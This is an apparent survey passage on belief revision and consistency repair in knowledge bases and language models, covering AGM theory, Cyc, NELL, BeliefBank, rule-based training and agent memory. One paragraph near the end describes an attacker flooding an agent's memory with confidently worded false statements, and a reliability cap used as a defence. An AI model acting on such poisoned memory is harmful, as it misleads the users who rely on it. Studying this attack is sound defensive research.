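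The AGM theory of belief revision represents what someone believes as a set of sentences, K, that contains everything its members entail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* distinguishes two ways of adding a sentence to K. *Expansion* adds the sentence and its consequences and removes nothing. *Revision* also removes other sentences when the result would otherwise be inconsistent. Unlike a truth maintenance system, the theory doesn't record the reasons for beliefs.

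Suppose K includes the beliefs that the guidebook is reliable and that the date on the photograph is right, and the believer now learns that at most one of these is true. The believer first has to shrink K until it no longer entails that both are true. The candidates are the largest subsets of K that meet this requirement, since they give up as little as possible. Adding the new information to one of these subsets gives one of three kinds of outcome: the guidebook is right and the photograph wrong, the photograph is right and the guidebook wrong, or both are wrong. A *selection function* picks the best subsets, and the believer keeps the beliefs they all share.

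Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson also listed six basic conditions that any reasonable method of removing a sentence should meet. For example, the method must not add beliefs, and it must remove the sentence unless the sentence is a logical truth. They proved that a method meets all six conditions exactly when some selection function produces it. A method therefore meets them whether its selection function always favours guidebooks or always favours photographs.

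Having the selection function treat all the subsets as equally good does not work either, because revising K with a sentence that contradicts it then leaves only that sentence and its consequences. Someone who learned that the two sources conflict would also lose their beliefs about rivers and railways. If the function always picks a single subset, the revised set contains an answer to every question the language can express, including ones on which the believer had no opinion before.

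Useful methods lie between these extremes and need to rank possibilities by plausibility. If a believer finds it less plausible that both sources are wrong than that only one is, they can set aside the possibility that both are wrong and keep believing that the bridge came into use before 1900. Gärdenfors and Makinson later expressed such rankings in terms of how *entrenched* each sentence is, meaning how reluctant the believer is to give it up. Logic limits which rankings are sensible, but the ranking itself has to come from elsewhere, such as a source's track record. *BeliefBank*, a later system in the same tradition, uses a language model's own confidence. As in the museum example, the accuracy of the repaired beliefs depends on how good this outside information is.

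### Cyc and its separate contexts

Doug Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to give computers common sense. The staff wrote facts and rules in a logical language, eventually millions of them, and a program called an inference engine derived conclusions from them. The staff first tried to keep the whole collection consistent, but around 1990 they gave that up and divided it into contexts, called *microtheories*, each of which only had to be internally consistent. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc, set out a logic for such contexts in a 1991 doctoral thesis.

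The usual illustration is a pair of statements that most people accept: vampires do not exist, and Dracula is a vampire. They don't conflict, because the second is about a novel. Almost everything people know depends on conditions of this sort. "Unsupported objects fall" is true on the ground but not in orbit, and whether "the president lives in the White House" is true depends on the country. A context states the shared conditions once, so the statements inside it don't have to repeat them. Contexts also inherit from more general ones, so the context for the novel can still use ordinary knowledge about doors and daylight.

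Size was another reason, because people adding a statement to a knowledge base of millions can't foresee every conflict it will cause, but they can have a fair idea of what else a single context contains. When a user asks a question, the inference engine uses only one context and those it inherits from, so a contradiction with another context doesn't affect the answer.

Contexts work for the Dracula example, since both statements are true once their conditions are clear, but they can make a knowledge base less factually reliable by hiding a genuine disagreement. If two economists make incompatible claims about the effect of a minimum wage in the same place and year, putting each claim in a separate context keeps the checker from detecting the conflict, although at least one claim is still false. The people who assign statements to contexts have to distinguish a difference in conditions from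 a mistake, because the checker cannot.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, proposed combining a knowledge base like Cyc with language models. They objected that language models produce text that is plausible but not necessarily correct. Cyc derives its answers step by step from statements that people have selected, so a reader can inspect every step and trace each piece of knowledge to its source. In the combined system, the knowledge base would help reject the model's false statements, and the model would generate candidate statements to add to the knowledge base.

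They list 16 things a trustworthy general AI should be able to do. According to VentureBeat's *How LLMs could benefit from a decades-long symbolic AI project*, they thought most of these depended on knowledge, reasoning and models of the world, and that language models were weak in all three. Their judgement about reasoning is out of date, but the worry that language models produce plausible falsehoods still applies.

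A logic that can express most of what people say in English usually makes inference too slow to be practical. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc nevertheless reasons in real time in higher-order logic, which can make statements about properties and relations as well as about individual things. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus (2023) describes their paper as a review of what Cyc tried to do and a call to reconcile the two traditions. The paper proposes a plan and does not test whether it improves accuracy.

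The plan has two problems. A knowledge base can contradict a model only on subjects it covers, and people had to write its contents. If the model supplies new statements to widen that coverage, someone has to check them, or the base will fill up with the model's mistakes. A project at Carnegie Mellon University had already faced a version of the second problem.

### NELL: a knowledge base that fills itself

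The Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, began reading web pages around the clock in January 2010. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes a run of 67 days. NELL started with 123 categories, such as "city" and "baked good", and 55 relations, such as which sport a team plays. It was given 10 to 15 examples of each and had to find more examples.

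They also supplied the rules that linked these categories and relations. *Mutual-exclusion rules* identified categories that cannot share a member, such as athletes and cities. *Type rules* restricted what a relation can connect. For example, the relation between a city and its country must link a city to a country.

Four components of NELL proposed new facts. One learned phrases that tend to surround members of a category, such as "mayor of X" for cities. Another took names from lists and tables on web pages. A third used the form of the words, and learned for instance that names ending in "peak" are often mountains. The fourth derived new relations from old ones with rules it had learned, such as "if an athlete is in the NBA, the athlete plays basketball". People reviewed these rules and approved 92% of them. One rule they rejected located any media company that was also a blog in New York.

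Another program decided which proposals became beliefs. It accepted a proposal if one component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several components proposed it with less confidence. But it did not add an item to a category if the item already belonged to a category that excluded it. It also rejected a relation unless both items in it were at least candidates for the right types.

The probabilities themselves came from a rough formula. If c of the phrases NELL had learned pointed to the same fact, the fact got a probability of

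1 − 0.5^c.

Three phrases give 0.875, which is not enough on its own, and four give about 0.94. The formula assumes that each phrase is wrong half the time, independently of the others. If the phrases tend to be wrong in the same cases, their agreement is much weaker evidence, as with the witnesses who name Smith.

NELL never withdrew a belief during this run, so it rejected any new proposal that conflicted with an old belief. In the language of belief revision, it ranked its beliefs by age. This had some justification, because the early beliefs turned out to be the most accurate, but an early mistake could keep out a true belief for good. An ambiguous name could do the same, because this version worked with strings of words rather than the things they stand for. Once it had accepted "apple" as a food, a rule that no food is a company would have stopped it from recording the computer maker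 as a company.

### What the rules caught and what slipped through

Besides rejecting individual proposals, exclusion rules gave the program negative examples. A program that starts from a dozen examples of cities has no examples of non-cities, so it cannot easily detect that a phrase like "went to X" is too general. Once categories exclude each other, every athlete and beverage becomes an example of a non-city, and the program can discard phrases that pick them up. Carlson and other members of the group tested this in a companion paper, *Coupled Semi-Supervised Learning for Information Extraction* (2010), by training extractors with and without the links between categories. The extractors trained with the links were significantly more accurate.

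That comparison is the best evidence that NELL's rules improved accuracy as well as consistency. The 67-day run had no matching run without the rules, so its results show how accurate NELL was with them but can't show how much they contributed to that accuracy.

After 66 rounds of reading, NELL had accepted 242,453 beliefs. People judged random samples, and Carlson and colleagues estimated that 74% of the beliefs were true. This figure is the knowledge base's *precision*, the share of accepted beliefs that are correct, and facts that NELL failed to find do not lower it. The judges were fairly lenient and accepted statements that had once been true, such as the name of a team's former coach. Precision fell as the rounds went on.

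| | Precision, rounds 1–22 | Rounds 23–44 | Rounds 45–66 | Beliefs added in rounds 45–66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | 90% | 71% | 57% | 76,116 |
| City | 92% | 80% | 96% | 1,002 |
| Scientist | 96% | 100% | 100% | 404 |
| Chief executive of a company | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9 |
| Trophy won by a team | 88% | 72% | 44% | 174 |
| Type of product | 28% | 44% | 20% | 195 |
| Card game | 40% | 20% | 0% | 2,472 |

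The figures for all beliefs come from 100 judgements per period, so each could be off by up to about ten points, but the fall from 90% to 57% is much too large to be chance. In the last third of the run, about 33,000 of the 76,000 new beliefs were false, even though they had all passed the same rules as the early ones.

The decline was partly due to NELL learning the easy facts first. The web mentions the best-known cities constantly, and later rounds had to work with rarer names. But Carlson and colleagues also found that mistakes led to further mistakes. NELL had correctly recorded cookies as baked goods. From web pages about browsers, it learned to associate the phrase "X are enabled in" with baked goods, and then used the phrase to find "persistent cookies". The component that looks at word forms also classed "persistent cookies" as a baked good, because the name ends in "cookies". Since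 two components supported this category, NELL accepted it.

The designers wanted components whose errors were unrelated, and these two use quite different evidence, the surrounding words and the name itself. But both had learned from the same belief about cookies, and the word's double meaning led both to the same error. No rule blocked the error, because NELL had not placed persistent cookies in any category that excludes baked goods.

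Card games failed for a similar reason. Spam about online casinos produced supposed games such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". Such a string belongs to no real category, so the exclusion rules had no conflict to detect. The type rule for kinds of product was too loose. It accepted any "item" on the right-hand side, so NELL recorded that Microsoft Office is a kind of PC. Carlson and colleagues suggested requiring a narrower category. NELL also accepted the belief that Dublin Airport is a city in Ireland. The type rule required only that the airport be under consideration as a city, and a stricter rule might have prevented the error.

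### The later years

NELL kept running, and *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reports that by July 2017 it held about 117 million beliefs, 3.81 million of them (about 3%) with high confidence. More than a million rules, many of them learned from its own beliefs, connected its learning tasks. The rules had become soft, so breaking one lowered a belief's score but did not rule the belief out. NELL could also delete beliefs whose confidence scores had fallen, so a belief's age no longer decided every conflict. To limit computation, each round checked a changed belief only against its direct neighbours, and the effects spread further over later rounds.

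Mitchell and colleagues tested how well NELL read at 12 points between 2010 and 2016. They judged about 11,000 statements from 18 categories and 13 relations, and found that its accuracy had risen. For each category and relation, they considered the 1,000 statements in which NELL was most confident, and gave it a higher score for ranking true statements above false ones. These scores cannot be compared with the 2010 figure of 74%, which covered everything NELL had accepted.

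Other things had changed besides consistency. NELL had gained several new components, including one that processed images. People had also submitted 85,088 corrections over the first 802 rounds, nearly all of them identifying false beliefs. The test excluded any statement that people had corrected, but NELL had learned from those corrections, so they may still have improved its results on the rest.

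NELL's accuracy still depended on which rules covered a subject. For rivers and body parts, more than 95% of its 1,000 most confident beliefs were true. For machine learning authors, well under half were, and many of the errors were computer scientists from other fields. Mitchell and colleagues think a competing category, such as human-computer interaction authors, would have helped NELL tell them apart. NELL had also wrongly learned, with high confidence, that phrases ending in "layer" name positions on a sports team, so it accepted "cloud layer" as one.

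### When agreement can measure accuracy

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that a program learning on its own can detect only whether it is consistent, not whether it is correct. If its predictions match what it reads, both may be right or both may be wrong in the same way. They leave open the question of when a learner that becomes more consistent also becomes more correct.

Emmanouil Platanios, Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell had given a partial answer in 2014. Take two components that answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name refers to a city, and are right with probabilities p and q. If their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so

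agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which can also be written as 2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Three components form three pairs, which give enough equations to find the three unknown accuracies. If the first and second components agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two values that involve the first component and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So 2p − 1 is 0.8, and the first component is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% and 70% for the other two, all without any labelled answers.

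The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make the first component right only 10% of the time. To rule this out, we have to assume that the components do better than chance, which is Lewis's demand that witnesses have some credibility of their own. It is equally necessary to assume that the components make their mistakes independently. If all three always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every question, and the equations would put their accuracy at 100%.

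NELL's components did not make fully independent errors, as the cookie example showed. Platanios and colleagues therefore replaced strict independence with the weaker assumption that more independent errors are more probable. On 15 of NELL's categories, their accuracy estimates were within 0.01 of the true values on average, though people had to label examples to check this. As of 2018, Mitchell and colleagues had not built the method into NELL.

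## A solver over a language model's answers, with rules written by people

NELL gathered its beliefs phrase by phrase from web pages. A language model has already learned from such pages, so a program can collect beliefs by asking the model questions. In 2021 Kassner and colleagues did this with Macaw, a small question-answering model. Their system, BeliefBank, stores Macaw's answers and uses rules supplied by people to change some of them.

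Each stored belief has a sentence, a label (true or false) and a weight between 0 and 1, which is the model's confidence in its answer. An example is "a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9. Each rule also has a weight, which is the penalty for breaking it.

Kassner and colleagues took most of the rules from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. They chose 121 common concepts, such as "mammal", turned ConceptNet's statements about them into rules like "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and removed the false ones by hand. For exclusion rules they also used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, and assumed that nothing belongs to two categories directly under the same parent. This produced 1,836 implications and 388 exclusions. Each exclusion counts as two rules, one for each direction, so the total is 2,612.

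The rule set also includes weaker rules that run backwards, from a property to the concepts that have it, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog, or a cat, or ...". These are meant to discourage the system from labelling everything false.

### Finding the cheapest set of labels

A solver for a standard problem called *weighted MaxSAT* changes the answers. Changing a belief or breaking a rule carries a penalty, and the solver looks for the set of true and false labels with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for changing one of Macaw's answers is Macaw's confidence in that answer multiplied by a scaling factor, which sets how much the model's answers count relative to the rules.

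Macaw said that a pine is a plant and also that it is a vertebrate. Kassner and colleagues do not give the weights in this case, so suppose they were as follows:

- "a pine is a plant": 0.8
- "a pine is a vertebrate": 0.9
- "a pine is a tree": 0.7
- "no plant is a vertebrate": 1.0 in each direction, so 2.0 in total
- "every tree is a plant": 1.0

If the system held only the first two beliefs, the solver would wrongly give up "plant", because doing so carries a penalty of 0.8, compared with 0.9 for giving up "vertebrate" and 2.0 for keeping both. Adding the belief about trees changes the result. Three statements have eight possible sets of labels.

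| Plant | Vertebrate | Tree | Unmet demands | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | Exclusion rule | 2.0 |
| True | False | True | Belief in "vertebrate" | 0.9 |
| False | True | True | Belief in "plant", rule about trees | 1.8 |
| False | True | False | Beliefs in "plant" and "tree" | 1.5 |
| True | True | False | Belief in "tree", exclusion rule | 2.7 |
| True | False | False | Beliefs in "vertebrate" and "tree" | 1.6 |
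| False | False | True | Beliefs in "plant" and "vertebrate", rule about trees | 2.7 |
| False | False | False | All three beliefs | 2.4 |

The option with the lowest total penalty is now to give up "vertebrate", even though Macaw held that belief most confidently. Giving up "plant" would mean either breaking the rule about trees or giving up "tree" as well. The real solver made the same repair for the same reason, since several of Macaw's other answers depended on a pine being a plant.

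Nobody could write out this table for the full problem. BeliefBank's test covers about 147 statements for each plant or animal, which allows some 10^44 sets of labels. Solvers avoid checking most of these individually by ruling out large groups at once.

Kassner and colleagues chose the rule weights and the scaling factor that worked best on 1,072 labelled facts about seven other entities, so the system needed some labelled data.

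### Accuracy and consistency moved separately

The test used 12,525 facts about 85 animals and plants, and the system answered them in ten equal batches. Most of the facts were false, so a system that answered "no" to everything would have been right most of the time. Kassner and colleagues therefore measured accuracy with a score called F1. It combines precision (P), here the share of accepted statements that are true, with recall (R), the share of true statements that the system accepts:

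F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

They also tested feedback, which puts three earlier answers about the same entity in front of each new question. In one version they picked these answers at random, and in the other they used the rules to pick the answers most likely to conflict with a wrong reply.

| | F1 after first batch | F1 after all ten | Consistency after first batch | Consistency after all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
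| Macaw alone | 69.2 | 69.3 | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Random feedback | 69.2 | 77.8 | 73.2% | 72.3% |
| Relevant feedback | 69.2 | 79.5 | 73.2% | 81.0% |
| Solver | 72.3 | 85.8 | 98.2% | 96.0% |
| Solver and relevant feedback | 72.4 | 86.6 | 98.8% | 97.0% |

Over the whole test, the solver raised consistency from about 72% to 96% and F1 from about 69 to 86. After the first batch, the answers were already 98% consistent, but F1 was only three points higher than without the solver. Over the next nine batches, consistency fell slightly, but F1 rose by more than 13 points because each new answer gave the solver more to compare the others with.

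Random feedback improved F1 by more than eight points without making the answers any more consistent. Kassner and colleagues can only speculate about why reminders from the model itself would help. The reminders may direct the model's attention to relevant facts, or settle which sense of a word like "swallow" applies. They can also do harm. When reminded of its own earlier mistake that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw changed its answer and denied that a poodle is a dog.

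### Why the solver helped

Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true, which gives an F1 of about 70. Nearly all of its errors therefore came from accepting false statements, such as that a poodle is a bathroom.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 statements are true. Macaw would accept 98 of the true statements and about 83 of the false ones. A solver that kept the 98 and removed 53 of the 83 would raise F1 to 86, about what BeliefBank achieved. Exclusion rules suit this task because they apply when a system accepts too many statements. They would do little to help a model that wrongly rejected true statements.

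The false answers were also easy to isolate. "A poodle is a dog", "a poodle is a mammal" and "a poodle is an animal" support one another, while "a poodle is a plant" conflicts with them and has little support. If Macaw had held many false beliefs about poodles that fitted together, the same solver could have removed the true ones.

### An answer key made with the same rules

The way Kassner and colleagues made their labels weakens the result. For each entity, they labelled by hand only the facts that no other fact implied, then used the implications and exclusions to derive the rest from these labels. They call the derived labels "silver" because some rules have exceptions.

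The solver used the same rules as the answer key, so it got credit for following them even where they were wrong. For example, a rule that birds can fly would make "a penguin can fly" true in the answer key, and the solver would gain a point for adding that belief.

This cannot explain the whole improvement, because some facts, such as that a pine is not a vertebrate or that a poodle is not a bathroom, are true regardless of how the labels were made. People had also checked the rules, so most of them were presumably right. But the paper gives no separate score for the facts labelled by hand, so we can't tell how much of the 16-point gain was real. It does show that a solver can use knowledge in rules to correct a model's answers. Someone had to supply that knowledge first, and for common animals and plants it was already in ConceptNet.

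### How a rat became a cat

Sometimes the solver replaced a correct answer with a false one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Under the backward rules, each of these is a weak sign that something is a cat. Suppose that overriding Macaw's answer and the rules that support it carries a total penalty of 1.9. Keeping the answer would violate ten backward rules with a weight of 0.2 each, for a penalty of 2.0, so the solver labels a rat as a cat.

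Weighted MaxSAT adds up penalties as though each rule provided separate evidence. But most animals with fur also have tails, so once we know that a rat has fur, its tail adds little evidence that it is a cat. Tuning the weights did not prevent this double counting, because all the backward rules shared one weight and all the other rules shared another.

In a brief trial, a person corrected the wrong beliefs left after the first batch, about six on average. By the end, F1 and consistency were each two points higher, not counting the direct effect of the corrections.

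Using such a system on ordinary questions would be harder, because a program would first have to recognise which rules apply. Kassner and colleagues report that Macaw answered that oxygen is colourless, then that its colour is blue. It also answered that oxygen is the gas plants produce, then that the gas plants produce is green. To catch the last conflict, a program has to work out that "the gas plants produce" refers to oxygen. It also needs a rule about colours, and nobody can write rules for every subject in advance. They suggest asking the model for the rules, and some of the same researchers later developed this idea in a system called REFLEX.

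### Training the rules into a model

BeliefBank needs its solver for as long as it is in use. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) instead changed the model's parameters so that its answers would obey the rules without a solver. Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the *loss*, and their loss depends on how much probability the model gives to combinations of answers that obey a rule.

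Take the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, a daffodil is mortal". Suppose the model gives the first statement a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.3. Only one combination breaks the rule, the one in which a daffodil is a flower but not mortal. If the two answers are independent, its probability is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.37, and the loss is

−log(0.37) = 0.99, using natural logarithms.

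Raising the probability of "mortal" to 0.9 would reduce the loss to 0.09, but lowering the probability of "flower" to 0.1 would reduce it to 0.07, so this loss alone would slightly favour the false repair. To prevent this, Calanzone and colleagues also use a version in which a database fixes whether the if-part is true. Given that a daffodil is a flower, the only acceptable combination is that it is both a flower and mortal, so the rule in effect adds a second label to the one from the database. The loss is then −log(0.9 × 0.3) = 1.31, and the model can reduce it only by raising the probability of at least one of the two true statements.

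They first trained Macaw, a model with 770 million parameters, on up to 1,072 BeliefBank facts about seven entities, then tested it on about 12,600 facts covering 85 other entities. They compared the results with those from ordinary training on labels and from ConCoRD, a 2022 system that applies a MaxSAT solver to a model's answers.

| | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw without further training | 0.81 | 0.83 |
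| ConCoRD | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Facts from if-parts, ordinary training | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Facts from if-parts, training with rules | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Random 10% of facts, ordinary training | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Random 10% of facts, training with rules | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Random 75% of facts, ordinary training | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Random 75% of facts, training with rules | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Training with rules beat the solver, and it far outperformed ordinary training when the labels covered only facts from the if-parts of rules. Ordinary training failed in that case because most of those facts were false, so the model learned to answer "no" to nearly everything. With labels for a random 10% of the facts (about 107 labels), ordinary training scored 0.91, the same as the solver. So the rules helped most when a whole class of facts had no labels. The test labels also came from BeliefBank, so a model trained on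 BeliefBank's rules had the same advantage as the original solver.

### How far the training carried over

Calanzone and colleagues then trained Llama 2, a larger 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. Training on implications raised its F1 on BeliefBank from 0.27 to 0.98, but the trained model gave a statement and its negation the same answer about 99% of the time, as if it ignored the word "not". Training on implications and negations together reduced this rate to 18%, but F1 was only 0.75. A single consistency score would have hidden the failure on negation, because the model trained only on implications looked almost perfect on them.

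The training carried over to new facts that resembled the old ones. In a test built from ConceptNet, the researchers trained the model on six broad categories, such as "dog" and "boat", then asked it about properties that 432 narrower categories share with them. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72, while the untrained model scored 0.47 when given two examples in its prompt. But training made the model worse at reasoning backwards from a negated statement, where consistency fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

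A test on less similar material could not show whether a model had learned to reason or only to agree. It used EntailmentBank, a collection of science statements arranged in chains of reasoning, such as why ice keeps its mass when it melts. The model trained on implications broke only about 2% of the steps, even in long chains. But all 2,635 statements in the test are true, and a model that always answers "yes" cannot break an implication. With yes-or-no prompts, this model answered "yes" to 2,557 of the statements and never answered "no". The version trained only on negations also never answered "no" with those prompts, and it scored 0.99.

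### Training on accuracy and getting consistency

Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*. They trained models to label claims correctly, without a loss for breaking rules, and measured whether this improved consistency. It should improve, since correct answers cannot contradict one another.

The training data contained 4,000 claims from Freebase, a large database of facts. Some were simple facts or false variants, and others joined two facts with "and" or "or". Each prompt also included related facts from the database, and the model had to classify the claim as correct or incorrect according to those facts. Across three small models and three databases, average accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.88 and average consistency from 0.74 to 0.88.

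These results mostly measure how well a model reads the list in its prompt. Without further training, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters was right about simple facts only 51% of the time without the list and 88% of the time with it. Without the list, it gave opposite answers to a true fact and its false variant in only 3% of cases.

The models also did better on many claims more complex than those they had trained on, but accuracy and consistency sometimes moved in opposite directions. When Ghosh and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters on claims of the form "p and (q or r)" using facts from NELL, its consistency rose from 0.75 to 0.85 while its accuracy fell from 0.42 to 0.38. For Google's Gemma-2B on claims of the form "p or (q and r)", accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.81 while consistency fell from 0.97 to 0.80. Statements about whether something exists with certain properties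 were harder. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these statements rose only from 0.57 to 0.66 after training on simpler claims, but reached 0.94 when the training included such statements.

Negated pairs were the clearest case of consistency without accuracy. Before training, the same model accepted both "neither p nor q" and the equivalent "not p, and not q" whatever the facts were, so it was 100% consistent but 25% accurate.

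Larger models did not need the training for simple facts. Ghosh and colleagues raised the accuracy of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters from 0.77 to 0.99, and of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 0.91 to 0.98, with clearer instructions alone. The longer the small models were trained, the worse they did on two general tests of knowledge and common sense.

A program can also respond to a contradiction by not answering. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) connects a language model to a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail every other statement. The system evaluates the case for and against each claim, and abstains when the results are inconsistent or uncertain. On two sets of factual questions, the method raised the average F1 for true and false claims by about six percentage points. The system answered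 fewer questions, so part of the gain may come from skipping hard ones.

### Belief stores for agents

Language models now often work as agents, which carry out tasks over days or weeks and keep notes on users, plans and decisions. Correct notes can later become false. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that notes that a user is free on Friday afternoon and concludes that a 3pm meeting is possible. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. A simple memory system corrects the note about the user's availability but keeps the conclusion about the meeting, because the user said nothing about the meeting, and the agent schedules it.

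Truth maintenance systems solved this problem in the 1970s, but another program gave them the reasons for each belief. Wang and colleagues' StateGraph has to work out the reasons from conversations. It picks pairs of notes that may be connected and has a language model judge whether the second would still hold if the first were no longer valid. When a note becomes invalid, StateGraph withdraws the notes that strictly depended on it, unless they have independent support. It marks notes with a weaker connection to the invalid one as uncertain.

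Wang and colleagues, who designed StateGraph, tested it on a small set of 50 cases that they wrote themselves. They measured how well it found the notes affected by a change, compared with their own version of an earlier system, CUPMem. StateGraph scored 6.9 points higher for direct consequences and 26 points higher for those at least three steps away. On public tests of long-term memory, which are scored on the system's answers, it did about as well as other systems or better on most datasets. The large gains are therefore in tracing consequences, and the effect on answers is less certain.

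*Grounded Continuation* (2026) also records which statements in a conversation depend on which. It reports that its program finds every statement affected by a change when it has the correct dependencies. With five models, the program also answered questions more accurately than ordinary retrieval, which looks up relevant passages, on two tests where information changes. *PACMI* (2026) describes its method as a truth maintenance system for agent memory. The method gives notes degrees of validity and keeps outdated ones, since an old address is still the right answer to a question about where someone used to live.

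None of these methods decides which of two conflicting reports to believe. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested a memory called Nous that does. For each attribute of a person or thing, it stores a probability for every possible value and updates them with Bayes's theorem. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.87 that Ana works at a bakery, 0.08 that she works at a bank and 0.05 that her employer is unknown. It then reads that she works at a bank. If it treats the report as 99% reliable and divides the remaining 1% equally between the other two values, the new probability for the bank is

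0.99 × 0.08 / (0.99 × 0.08 + 0.005 × 0.87 + 0.005 × 0.05) = 0.95.

One report has overturned a confident belief, much as if the memory had kept the latest value. If the report were 60% reliable, the probability for the bank would rise only to 0.21, and the bakery would still be more likely.

Singh's results fit this arithmetic. On three long conversations from a standard memory test, replacing the Bayesian update with a rule that always keeps the latest value did not reduce accuracy, because ordinary conversations contain few unreliable contradictions. Nous scored 100 on an artificial test full of contradictions and outdated facts, where it estimated each statement's reliability from its wording, for example whether the speaker sounded unsure. Keeping the latest value scored 67, and a language model that read the unprocessed notes scored 90.

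An attacker can exploit this by wording a false statement confidently, and one such statement received a reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore capped each statement's reliability at the level of trust in its source. When an attacker flooded the memory with false statements, simpler memories always accepted the false value, while Nous with the cap never did. The cap works only if the system can trace each statement to its original source, even when the statement arrives through a trusted intermediary, and Nous cannot yet do this.

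## A solver with rules the model writes itself

BeliefBank's rules cover animals and plants, so they don't help with a question about heating ice, which needs rules such as "melting ice leaves a puddle". In 2022 and 2023, researchers published three systems that kept BeliefBank's MaxSAT solver but had language models supply the rules. All three used models that are weak by today's standards.

### Links from a classifier

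*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduces ConCoRD, which pairs a question-answering model with a *natural language inference* classifier. The classifier reads two sentences and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. It learns this from a large collection of labelled sentence pairs, so people don't have to write rules for particular topics, such as capitals or birds.

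In one example, a model's most likely answer is Tbilisi for both the capital of Afghanistan and the capital of Georgia. ConCoRD turns every candidate answer into a statement, and the classifier labels "Tbilisi is the capital of Afghanistan" and "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia" as contradictory. ConCoRD then picks one answer per question by scoring each combination of answers. It multiplies the odds of the chosen answers, p / (1 − p), and if two of them contradict each other, it also multiplies by 1 minus the classifier's confidence in the contradiction.

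Suppose the model gives Tbilisi 0.55 and Kabul 0.45 for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi 0.9 and Atlanta 0.1 for Georgia, and the classifier is 90% confident. Ignoring a setting that balances the two models, the best three combinations are:

- Kabul and Tbilisi: 0.82 × 9 = 7.4
- Tbilisi and Tbilisi: 1.22 × 9 × 0.1 = 1.1
- Tbilisi and Atlanta: 1.22 × 0.11 = 0.14

ConCoRD therefore changes the first answer from Tbilisi to Kabul. If the model had assigned higher confidence to Tbilisi for Afghanistan than for Georgia, the same calculation would have produced two wrong answers.

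Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on BeliefBank's questions with two sizes of Macaw. They also ran their solver with BeliefBank's own rules instead of the classifier.

| | F1, Macaw alone | F1, rules written by people | F1, links from the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw, 770 million parameters | 0.831 | 0.862 | 0.914 |
| Macaw, 3 billion parameters | 0.855 | 0.905 | 0.931 |

The classifier did better than the rules written by people, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that discarding links in which the classifier had little confidence helped. The result also partly answers the objection that BeliefBank's solver used the same rules as its answer key, because ConCoRD's links came from the classifier.

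Gains were smaller on other tasks. On groups of questions about one picture, such as "What color is the horse?" and "Is the horse brown?", ConCoRD raised one model's accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6% and another's from 78.4% to 80.4%. It chose between each model's two most likely answers, and always picking the better one would have given 82.4% and 88.2%. The best classifier also varied by task. The one that did best on questions people had typed into a search engine did worst on BeliefBank, so users need some labelled questions to choose a classifier.

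ConCoRD compares only statements that are among the candidate answers, two at a time. Mitchell and colleagues open their paper with the example of a model that answers yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether birds have feet, but no when asked whether a sparrow has feet. No two of these answers contradict each other, so a classifier that compares two of them can find the conflict only if it has already learned the fact that would complete the argument.

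### Reasons for and against

Rules can also come from the model's own explanations. In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) worked with OpenAI's GPT-3, whose explanations often failed to support its answers. The model also accepted both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero".

Their method, named after Socrates' way of questioning, collects reasons for and against a claim. For the claim that Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars, a program has GPT-3 complete both "True, because" and "False, because". For "false", GPT-3 writes that Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek. The program turns this into the rule that if the explanation is true, the claim is false.

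The program then asks GPT-3 about the explanation and about its negation. If GPT-3 accepts one and rejects the other, the program keeps the explanation. Otherwise it asks for reasons for and against the explanation itself, and drops that line of reasoning if these are unstable too. Each explanation E that passes gets a weight of

[P(E) − P(not E)] / [P(E) + P(not E)],

where P is the probability that GPT-3 answers "true". If it gives 0.9 for the explanation and 0.3 for the negation, the weight is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. A MaxSAT solver then labels the claim and all the explanations.

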